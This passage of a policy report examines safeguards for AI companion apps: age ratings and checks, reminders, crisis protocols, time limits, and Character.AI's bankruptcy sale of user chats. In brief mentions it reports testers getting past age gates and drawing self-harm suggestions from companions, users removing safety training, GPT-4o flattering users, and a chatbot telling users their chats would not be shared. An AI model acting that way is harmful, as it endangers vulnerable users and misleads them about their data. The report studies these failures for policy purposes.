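App stores could keep children away from companion apps before any of these checks apply, because parents can block downloads by age rating. But the ratings depend on developers' own answers about their apps, and 60% of the 4,346 companion apps that Deepsee.io examined had ratings that allowed minors.

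The ratings also change. On Apple's store, 132 of the apps moved to a lower age rating and 120 to a higher one. Of those that moved down, 57 went straight from 17+ to 4+. Most changes on Google Play were to stricter ratings, but Replika went from Mature 17+ to Teen.

The 60% figure counts apps rather than users, so it overstates how poorly Apple assigns age ratings to the products most people use. The biggest companion apps on Apple's store are rated 17+, and apps with that rating received 81% of all user reviews and ratings in the sample. On Google Play, however, Character.AI and Talkie were both rated Teen, and each had 50 million downloads.

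Developers pay no fee for an accurate age rating, but it hides their apps from teenagers whose parents filter downloads. This gives developers a reason to choose a lower rating.

### What an age check costs

Ofcom concluded that the direct costs of age checks are not prohibitively high. Its evidence comes mainly from pornography, social media and dating services, not AI companions. Many pornography sites lost visitors when they introduced checks, and those that depended on advertising lost revenue. One provider dropped a digital identity method after a week because users gave up partway through.

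If each check cost ten cents, for example, checking a million users would cost $100,000 once. At Character.AI's August 2026 revenue of about 44 cents per monthly user, a million users would bring in about $440,000 a month, so most established services could afford the fee. A small site with few paying customers would find it harder. Ofcom found age checks on about 90% of the high-traffic pornography sites it examined, but on 25% or fewer of the low-traffic ones.

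The cost of losing users depends on whether they pay. If all 59,400 blocked adults in the earlier example left, revenue would fall by about $26,000 a month at Character.AI's average revenue per user. Compute costs would fall by about $34,000 a month, so losing typical free users could save money, though losing a $9.99 subscriber usually would not.

Operators can run fewer age checks by requiring them only for adult features. Five social media services in Ofcom's review asked for proof of age only when someone tried to open restricted material. A companion app could do the same for romantic features and accept a credit card payment as proof of age. That would suit subscribers, although eight in ten current and former users of online pornography told Ofcom they were uncomfortable proving their age with a credit card.

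### Do reminders reduce attachment?

A notice that a character is AI can correct a user's belief that it is human, but people can also become attached to a character they know is AI. Participants in the trial by Kirk and colleagues knew they were using a chatbot, and Character.AI's users confided in its characters despite the notices in their chats.

A reminder also reaches fewer people the later it appears. In The Bureau of Investigative Journalism's *Meet the developers cashing in on AI intimacy* (2026), the founder of OpenCharacter, a small companion platform, said that its average user spent about 30 minutes a day on it and the top 1% spent three to four hours. Even if users did all their chatting in one session each day, a reminder every three hours would reach only about one in a hundred of them. Character.AI told the Australian regulator that it notified minors after an hour, which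 would reach far more people.

Reminders could hurt some of the people they are supposed to protect. An isolated user may already know that her companion is software and talk to it because nobody else is available. Reminding her tells her nothing new and may make her feel more alone, especially if the notice interrupts her as she describes wanting to die. But someone who has begun to believe that a character is a real person trapped in the app may need a reminder long before three hours have passed.

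This is a reason to choose the reminder's timing and wording carefully, and perhaps to pair it with a suggestion to contact a particular friend. An operator could randomly assign users to different reminders and ask them about distress and attachment some weeks later. Counting how many people closed the app would not be enough, since some may leave because the reminder upset them.

Reminder notices cost almost nothing to display. If they shorten sessions, they reduce income only for operators that earn money from messages or advertising.

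### How crisis protocols work

A crisis protocol has to detect danger, change the character's reply and refer the user to help. The simplest detector looks for words on a list. A classifier, a program trained to sort messages into categories, can also use context. Some operators instead use the companion's own language model to detect danger.

eSafety's *Findings from transparency notices on AI companion apps* sets out what four operators said they were doing between July and September 2025. The regulator did not test the answers.

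| Service | Detection of self-harm in users' messages | Response, according to the operator |
|---|---|---|
| Character.AI | Word list and classifiers | Directs the user to help |
| Chai | Classifier that judges the user's intent, though not on every model | A different model replies with "resources and de-escalation" |
| Nomi | Filters on half its models, but not its own main model | Relies on the companion to respond with empathy |
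| Chub AI | None | None |

The regulator nevertheless listed Chai among the services that did not direct users to help. Its report does not explain the difference, which may depend on what counts as a referral.

Fiction makes it harder to detect users in crisis. Chai said it deliberately avoided software that labels text as positive or negative because that was "a technically inappropriate tool for fiction storytelling". The objection is fair, since tragedies contain despair and an operator that interrupted every sad scene would soon lose its role-players. But a filter that ignores everything inside a story will miss users who express their own distress through a character.

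The operators' answers don't show how often their tools make either mistake. Chub AI had no error rates. Nomi had stopped recording some of its rates and didn't know others. Chai described its rates only as high, medium or low. Character.AI said it measured precision (the share of alerts that are correct) and recall (the share of real cases it catches), but that its methods didn't produce a single error rate.

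Outside testers have found serious failures. Common Sense Media's *AI Companions Decoded* (2025) reports assessments of Character.AI, Nomi, Replika and other products, carried out with specialists from Stanford's Brainstorm Lab. Common Sense Media concluded that nobody under 18 should use them. Presenting the findings, Robb said testers easily got around age gates and protections for teenagers, and received harmful advice, including suggestions about self-harm.

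Such tests show that a safeguard can fail, but not how often it fails for ordinary users. The products have also changed since the tests. Character.AI has ended open-ended chat for minors, and Nomi told the regulator it had added a permanent hidden instruction to reject encouragement of self-harm. Checking whether that instruction works would require a new test, preferably one that sends the same crisis messages hundreds of times, both plainly and inside role-play.

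### Who answers the alerts?

Showing a helpline number is cheap, but operators also need people to check the detectors, handle appeals and review reports. The four companies differed most in this staffing. Character.AI had 37 safety staff, including 11 contracted moderators, and Chai had the equivalent of 6.5 full-time staff. Nomi had seven employees in total, none of whom worked solely on safety.

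With 12 million monthly users, Character.AI would have had about one safety worker for every 320,000 users. Even so, the staff were a substantial expense. If its 26 in-house safety workers each cost as much as its average employee in 2026, roughly $30,000 a month, together they would cost about $0.8 million a month, or 15% of the company's revenue in its best month. The real cost was probably lower, because moderators usually earn less than engineers and some of the engineers had other duties.

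Small developers may review flagged conversations themselves. Rudolf Fancsiki, who runs the role-play app AICHIKI with his wife, told the Bureau that the two of them read the conversations their system flags. They pay no wages for this work, but it leaves two people responsible for every emergency, and the owners may read users' private chats.

### Time limits and parental controls

A time limit applies only to accounts that the operator treats as belonging to minors, and only within one app. Teenagers can avoid it by registering again as adults, as Deepsee.io's testers did, or by using up their two hours on one service and then switching to another.

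The effect of a time limit also depends on how people already use the product. A two-hour daily limit would hardly affect the average OpenCharacter user. It might help a teenager who chats through the night get some sleep, but it would do less for one who spends 40 minutes a day on a companion and has stopped seeing friends.

The Knight-Georgetown Institute's *Age Assurance Online* (2026) suggests that milder default restrictions, such as silencing notifications at certain hours, may stay effective longer than bans because they give teenagers less reason to evade age checks. A teenager who can still talk to a favourite character has little to gain from using an adult's face to pass an age scan.

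Parental controls let families choose their own limits. Ambrose (2026), in *How Policymakers Should (and Shouldn’t) Address Chatbot Safety for Children*, a paper for a technology policy think tank, prefers them to time limits set by law and to age checks for everyone. Ambrose proposes that parents mark a device as a child's once and that apps be required to read that setting. This would spare most adults from a face scan, but it would protect only children whose parents use it. According to eSafety, Apple's age checks for app downloads in 2025 also applied only when parental controls were on.

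For operators, these tools mainly reduce visits. Notifications bring people back, and some developers make them personal. Noé Campo, who runs the companion site Seewa AI, built a system that sends users who have been away for several days emails such as "I miss you, is your boss still annoying you?" An operator that turned off such messages would save a little money but lose some of the subscriptions they bring in.

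### Do strict rules push users to riskier services?

Some users do move from Character.AI to other platforms. Dennis Colley, the developer of HereHaven, told the Bureau that people were leaving Character.AI and that he was "totally trying to capitalise on it". He said his core users were roughly 16 to 25 years old. Minh Luong, who built OpenCharacter, said his first 10,000 users came from a few Reddit comments and paid TikTok promotion, and that people from Character.AI communities arrived "almost immediately". OpenCharacter later reached 100,000 users.

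The services these users move to may protect them less. OpenCharacter let people connect their own models, including ones whose developers had removed the safety training. Seewa AI promised encrypted conversations, but Campo could read them all. A companion that runs entirely on someone's own computer would be more private, but no company would check the user's age or respond to a crisis. Some users already teach one another to build chatbots without safeguards, according to a former analyst the Bureau interviewed.

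These accounts don't show that most users leave for riskier services. OpenCharacter's 100,000 users are less than 1% of Character.AI's 12 million, and not all of them came from Character.AI. Seewa AI had fewer than 400 users. The developers supplied the numbers, and the Bureau's investigation did not track individual users between services.

Data on whether users switch to services without age checks is better for pornography sites, although people may be less loyal to a site than to a companion. Ofcom compared 58 pornography sites before and after Britain's age checks began in July 2025. Visits to sites with checks fell sharply, while 10 of the 17 sites without checks gained visitors. One of those went from nearly 10,000 visitors a day to about 25,000. But about half the children aged 8 to 14 who visited pornography sites went only to sites with checks, which suggests that checks deterred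 many of them.

A rule can reduce harm even if some people get around it. Suppose teenagers blocked from a companion service face three times the original risk if they move to an unregulated one, and no risk if they stop using companions. Blocking them would reduce the total risk if fewer than a third of them moved. Nobody knows the real numbers for companions, and the calculation leaves out any benefit that teenagers lose.

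Regulators can also pursue the services that users move to. Ofcom opened 23 investigations into the providers of 88 adult services, and 73% of the services then added age checks or blocked British visitors. But people can get around a country block with a VPN, software that hides a user's location. Before Chub AI withdrew from Australia, it showed people there a message that explained that the law restricted some content and advised, "Please use a VPN".

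## What happens to users when a companion is changed, sold or shut down?

A user can lose a companion overnight because the operator controls the model, the memory and the servers. Some users have grieved when an update changed how their companion behaved, even though the app still worked. If an operator goes bankrupt, a buyer that users have never heard of can acquire their chats. Privacy laws in several places let users copy or delete their data, but California's and New York's companion laws don't appear to require an operator to end a service gradually or help users who are upset by losing it. Character.AI's bankruptcy sale, which a judge had yet to approve in early December 2026, raised most of these problems.

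### When an update changes the character

In February 2023, Luka removed erotic role-play from Replika, although many people had bought the Pro subscription to get it. Characters that had acted as lovers began to change the subject. Users wrote on Reddit that their partners had become strangers, and the forum's moderators posted links to suicide-prevention services. In late March, Luka restored the feature for people who had joined before February 1, but not for newer users.

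De Freitas and colleagues studied the episode in *Lessons from an App Update at Replika AI* (2024). They examined Reddit posts from before and after the change, then tested their explanation in experiments. Many users felt that a different companion had replaced the original. Those who felt this mourned more and valued the new version less. The researchers also found that users of companion apps felt closer to their companion than to their best human friend.

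The Reddit posts can't show what share of Replika's users grieved, because people who didn't mind the change had less reason to post. Some of the anger was also what any company could expect after withdrawing a feature customers had paid for. But the finding about identity implies that users can lose a character even if the operator keeps its name, persona and memories, when new software makes it behave differently.

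Changing a general assistant can upset users too. On August 7, 2025, OpenAI replaced GPT-4o, which many ChatGPT users had grown attached to, with GPT-5. Users complained that the new model was colder, and within days OpenAI let paying subscribers choose the old one again. On January 29, 2026, it announced that it would withdraw GPT-4o from ChatGPT on February 13. It said that only 0.1% of users still chose the model each day, but ChatGPT had hundreds of millions of users, so that was hundreds of thousands of people. Users protested again, although this time OpenAI had given them two weeks' notice.

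Changing a model is sometimes right even when it causes users grief. GPT-4o was known for flattering its users, and an operator may need to remove a feature quickly because it is hurting people. The operator can reduce the grief by warning users and explaining the change.

### When the whole service closes

Soulmate, a small companion app, shut down at the end of September 2023. Jaime Banks, a communication researcher, collected accounts from dozens of its users for *Deletion, Departure, Death* (2024). Some described the closure as a death, while others took it calmly. Some tried to rebuild their companion on another app.

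Users can only partly rebuild a companion in another app. They can copy over its persona description and, if they have an export of their old chats, give the new character memories from them. But they can't take the model, so the new character may have the same history and talk in a noticeably different way. These users may therefore face the same problem as Replika's users did after the update.

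### How Character.AI came up for sale

Character.AI filed for Chapter 11 on October 12, 2026, after years of spending more than it earned. In *An Update on Character.ai*, it told users it would wind the platform down unless someone made a workable offer to keep it running. Subscriptions stayed active and billing did not change. The company said it intended to warn subscribers before any change to paid features. It reminded users that they could export their data or delete their accounts, and linked to a page of support resources.

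Disney made the first bid, offering $20 million for a licence to some of Character.AI's intellectual property in an agreement dated October 13, according to *Chapter 11 Update and Transaction Notice* (2026) and later announcements. The licence is non-exclusive, so Character.AI could still sell the platform to someone else. The News International's *Character.ai sells app and ongoing business for $24.7M cash in bankruptcy auction* (2026) reports that the licence excludes the consumer app and users' chat histories. Dupré's *Bankrupt Chatbot Startup Looking to Sell Troves of Child Data* (2026) reports that Disney also planned to hire most of the workforce. The deal would therefore have raised money for Character.AI's creditors without keeping users' companions running.

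For users, the more important bidder was Smirks and Pangs Acquisition LLC. On November 14, when the company was one day old, Character.AI chose it as the "stalking horse" for the platform, meaning the bidder whose offer sets the minimum for an auction. It offered $10 million in cash and agreed to take on certain liabilities. *Character.AI will auction chats from 2.1 million minors' accounts Tuesday* (Hong, 2026) reports that Character.AI asked the court to keep the bidder's financial backer confidential, arguing that disclosure could expose the backer's investment strategy.

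The judge approved Smirks and Pangs as the opening bidder on condition that Character.AI name the bidder's backer, which turned out to be Octave Advisors, a New York investment firm. The Justice Department's bankruptcy watchdog and a privacy adviser to the court then withdrew their objections to the bidder's role, according to Giella's *List of States Sounding Alarm on AI Company Selling Kids' Data*. Those objections concerned who could open the auction, so withdrawing them did not settle whether the sale itself was acceptable.

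The auction took place on December 1, and Character.AI announced the result the next day. Smirks and Pangs won the platform with a bid of more than $32 million in cash and other consideration. The News International reports that $24.7 million of this was cash. Disney won its licence for $20 million. If the deal with Smirks and Pangs falls through, a backup bidder, Immersive Holdings LLC, is entitled to buy the platform.

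The cash price is nearly two and a half times the opening bid, but less than five months of Character.AI's revenue at the August 2026 rate. The platform was then losing $8 million to $9 million a month, so if the new owner changed nothing, its losses would match the purchase price in about three months. Changes are therefore likely, even though the service is due to continue. The buyer could charge more, show more advertisements, move users to cheaper models or find new uses for their data.

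Neither sale is final. Judge Brendan Shannon is due to consider both in Delaware on December 7 and 8, and Character.AI expects to complete them around December 31.

### What the states object to

Attorneys general from 41 states and the District of Columbia asked the court to reject Character.AI's terms for selling the platform in November. They said the sale covered chats from more than 21 million US accounts, over 2.1 million of them registered to minors. The company has only about 12 million monthly users worldwide, so many of the chats may belong to people who stopped using the app long ago and don't know it is for sale.

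The chats include sexual conversations and talk of self-harm, eating disorders and suicidal thoughts, some of it with characters posing as therapists or doctors. Each chat comes with the user's profile and technical data such as an IP address, according to the Illinois Attorney General's *Attorney General Raoul Challenges Plan to Auction Off Character.AI Users’ Private Chats* (2026). The data also includes risk scores that the company gave to users it had flagged. An operator may create such a score to protect someone, but the score can still be sold in a bankruptcy.

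Thirty-nine states and the District of Columbia had earlier asked for nine conditions on user data in a sale of Character.AI. Rijo (2026) reports in *Character.ai sale contract omits 40 attorneys general's user data conditions* that the company's template contract for bidders contained none of them.

The contract that Smirks and Pangs signed on November 16 did include promises from Character.AI about users' consent, age checks and dealings with regulators. But those promises expire when the sale closes, according to Rijo (2026), in *Character.ai's $10m sale hinges on moving chats without further consent*. The contract also requires a court order that:

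- lets the chats and account data move "without requiring any further consent of any third parties"
- protects the buyer from liability for users' interactions with the platform before the sale
- imposes no obligations on the buyer that it has not accepted

Under the second condition, anyone who says a character harmed them before the sale could not recover damages from the new owner and would have to claim against what remains of the old company. Disney's payment and the reported cash from Smirks and Pangs come to $44.7 million, but Character.AI had more than $50 million in debt when it filed, so there may be little left for these claimants.

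The states also complained that the November terms left the buyer free to ignore the privacy policy and users' deletion requests, and to resell the data. They said bidders had received information about the company's safety failures that the court and users had not seen, and that the only employee the buyer had to hire was Character.AI's top lawyer. The states wanted the court to exclude children's chats and other sensitive data from the sale and to attach conditions protecting everyone else.

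### What the company says

Character.AI gives a very different account in *Character.ai Announces Successful Completion of Section 363 Sales Auction*. The company says the transaction is "not a sale of user data to a data buyer", because Smirks and Pangs is buying the platform to run it. User information moves with the platform so that people keep their accounts, characters and chat histories. The company also says the buyer will not receive under-18 users' accounts or any data associated with them.

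The two accounts partly describe different deals, since the states were objecting to the November terms and the company was describing the result of a later auction. If the final contract excludes minors' accounts, the states have won one of their main demands, though the announcement doesn't credit them.

The evidence on what the buyer intends is mixed. According to The News International, it is acquiring 58 contracts for servers and AI infrastructure, which would be of little use to a company that only wanted the chats. But the buyer is new and backed by an investment fund, and Disney is hiring most of the people who know how to run the platform, presumably including some who work on safety. Even a buyer that intends to run the service could later use the chats to target advertisements or train other models, unless the contract, the court or the law prevents it.

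Excluding minors' accounts would also protect fewer young people than it seems to. Some teenagers registered with false adult birth dates, so the company may treat their accounts as adults'. Other users confided in a character as minors but are adults now. In their filing, the states ask the court to protect chats that people wrote as minors, which would include a 19-year-old's conversations from when she was 15. The company's announcement refers to accounts of under-18 users, so it may not cover those conversations.

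Teenagers could also lose their old chats if their accounts don't move to the new owner. Character.AI had let minors read those chats after it ended open-ended chat for them in 2025. The announcement contains no plan to warn them or help them save anything first. Leaving their accounts out is still probably right, since strangers' access to a child's intimate chats is a more serious harm than losing the archive, but the company could reduce the loss by giving teenagers a deadline and a simple way to download their chats.

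### Can the models forget the chats?

Leaving chats out of a sale doesn't remove them from a model already trained on them. *Character.AI’s December Bankruptcy Sale is Too Soon to Protect Kids’ Data* (Jones, 2026) cites Character.AI documentation stating that the company trains its models on users' interactions. Models can sometimes reproduce personal information from their training data. The states therefore asked the judge to exclude certain sensitive data and the models trained on it from the sale.

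The Federal Trade Commission has gone that far before. In 2022, it obtained an order requiring WW International, formerly Weight Watchers, and its subsidiary Kurbo to destroy any models built with personal information they had collected from children under 13 through Kurbo's programme. An earlier order against Everalbum, a photo app, required it to destroy models it had built with users' biometric data.

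Jones wants the court to pause the sale until it knows how Character.AI built its models. According to the states' filings, the company told its proposed buyer that it had records showing where each model's transferred training data came from and which consents applied. An examiner could therefore start with those records instead of working backwards from the models.

The company loses so much money each month that it may not survive a long pause. Destroying the models would also change every character on the platform, which could distress users, as changes to Replika did. This doesn't justify keeping a model that the company had no right to build, but a remedy for one group of users could distress another, and the court would have to plan for both.

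### What bankruptcy law does with a privacy promise

A company can't escape a privacy promise just by going bankrupt, but a bankruptcy judge can sometimes let it break one. Congress wrote the main rule in 2005, a few years after Toysmart, a failed online toy shop, tried to sell customer data that it had promised never to share. The rule is in section 363 of the Bankruptcy Code and works in two steps:

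1. The judge looks at the privacy policy in force on the day the company filed. If the policy did not prohibit transferring personal information to outsiders, or if the sale is consistent with it, this rule does not prevent the sale.
2. If the sale would break the policy, the judge can approve it only after the appointment of a consumer privacy ombudsman and a hearing. The judge has to consider the circumstances of the sale, and can't approve it if someone shows that it would violate another law.

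A consumer privacy ombudsman is an independent adviser who tells the judge how a sale would affect customers' privacy and whether some other arrangement would protect them better. The ombudsman can recommend conditions but can't block the sale.

In Character.AI's case, the US Trustee, the Justice Department's bankruptcy watchdog, asked for an ombudsman on October 27. At a hearing three days later, the judge encouraged the company to consider one but did not order an appointment, according to *Character.AI's bankruptcy sale and the handling of user chats* (2026). The court later ordered one, and the Trustee gave notice on November 18 that it had appointed Lucy Thomson. That left her less than three weeks before the sale hearing to review some of the most sensitive data a consumer company could hold.

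The states and the company disagree about the first step. The states quote a line in Character.AI's policy that "we do not sell personal information for monetary consideration", while the company argues that the policy already permits the transfer. Both could be quoting the policy accurately, because a company can promise not to sell data in the ordinary course of business and also reserve the right to pass it on if the business is sold. The Trustee's office called the policy "ambiguous" and wanted the company to produce earlier versions and explain how it had told users about changes (Bot Mutiny, *DOJ Trustee Office Says Privacy Ombudsman Is Needed Over Possible Sale*, 2026). Someone who joined in 2023 may have agreed to a different version from the one in force when the company filed.

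Users may also have relied on what the characters told them. When someone asked whether their chats would be shared, a Character.AI chatbot replied, "Not without your explicit permission", according to a court filing quoted in *DOJ raises privacy concerns over potential sale of Character.AI chats* (Smalley, 2026). A chatbot's reply probably isn't a privacy policy under the Bankruptcy Code. But users are more likely to have read the reply than the company's policy, and it could support a claim that the company deceived them.

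California Attorney General Rob Bonta called this kind of conduct illegal under federal and California law. The objection is most persuasive for children under 13, because federal law requires a company to get a parent's verified consent before sharing a child's data, as the Illinois Attorney General points out. It is less clear-cut for adults, because California's main privacy law generally does not treat a transfer as a "sale" of data when a buyer takes over a bankrupt business and uses the data consistently with that law. But the buyer must respect opt-outs users gave the previous owner, and must tell users before using their data in ways materially inconsistent with the promises they received. Smirks and Pangs has a reasonable case under that exception if it runs the platform as announced, but not if it resells the chats.

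The new owner would also be an operator under the companion laws. The sale is expected to close around December 31, so the new owner could take control one day before New York begins banning unsafe features for minors and California begins requiring operators to determine users' ages. The sale order may protect the new owner from claims over chats that took place before the sale, but it would still be responsible for how the characters behave afterward.

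### What might an operator owe its users at the end?

Existing laws cover users' data much better than they cover users' relationships with their companions. The table lists five things that an operator might owe its users, along with the main legal duties and what Character.AI has done on each.

| What users might be owed | Is there a legal duty? | What Character.AI has done |
|---|---|---|
| Notice | Yes for a bankruptcy sale, and in the EU for changes that make a digital service noticeably worse | Announced the bankruptcy on the day it filed |
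| Export of chats | Yes in the EU, California and China, with differences in what the copy must include | Offers a download |
| Deletion | Yes in the same places, with exceptions | Offers account deletion, but the November contract did not bind the buyer to honour later requests |
| A gradual ending | None in California's or New York's companion laws | Phased out teenagers' chat over four weeks in 2025 |
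| Emotional support | None beyond the crisis protocol, which works only while the service is running | Linked to support resources |

Notice can miss the users it should reach. A court notice is mainly for creditors and bidders, and a blog post reaches users who follow the company. An operator could put the message in the app and also email people who no longer open the app, since they may have the most reason to delete old chats. EU customers who receive notice of a harmful change can cancel without charge, which would help someone who had paid for a year just before the companion changed.

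Deletion works best when users can export their chats first. Otherwise, they have to choose between privacy and keeping the record of a relationship. An export is more useful if it includes the character's persona and saved memories, since a new app needs both to recreate the character. But another user may own the persona, so an operator can't always hand it over.

Nobody appears to have tested whether a gradual ending hurts less than a sudden one. Many participants in the trial by Kirk and colleagues chose to say goodbye to their chatbot, so some people evidently want a farewell. But a countdown could make users spend their last weeks chatting more and dreading the end. An operator could soften the loss by having the character explain the closure truthfully, without pleading or claiming it is about to die, and by directing distressed users to a person or a helpline.

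The practical obstacle is that an operator usually closes a service when it has run out of money. A month of normal chat at Character.AI's 2026 average would cost about $7 million in compute alone. A read-only archive would cost far less, since the model would not generate replies, and it would give people time to download their chats. Legislators could require operators to set aside enough money for an archive while they are still earning, much as EU law requires package-holiday companies to arrange protection for customers in case the company goes bust.
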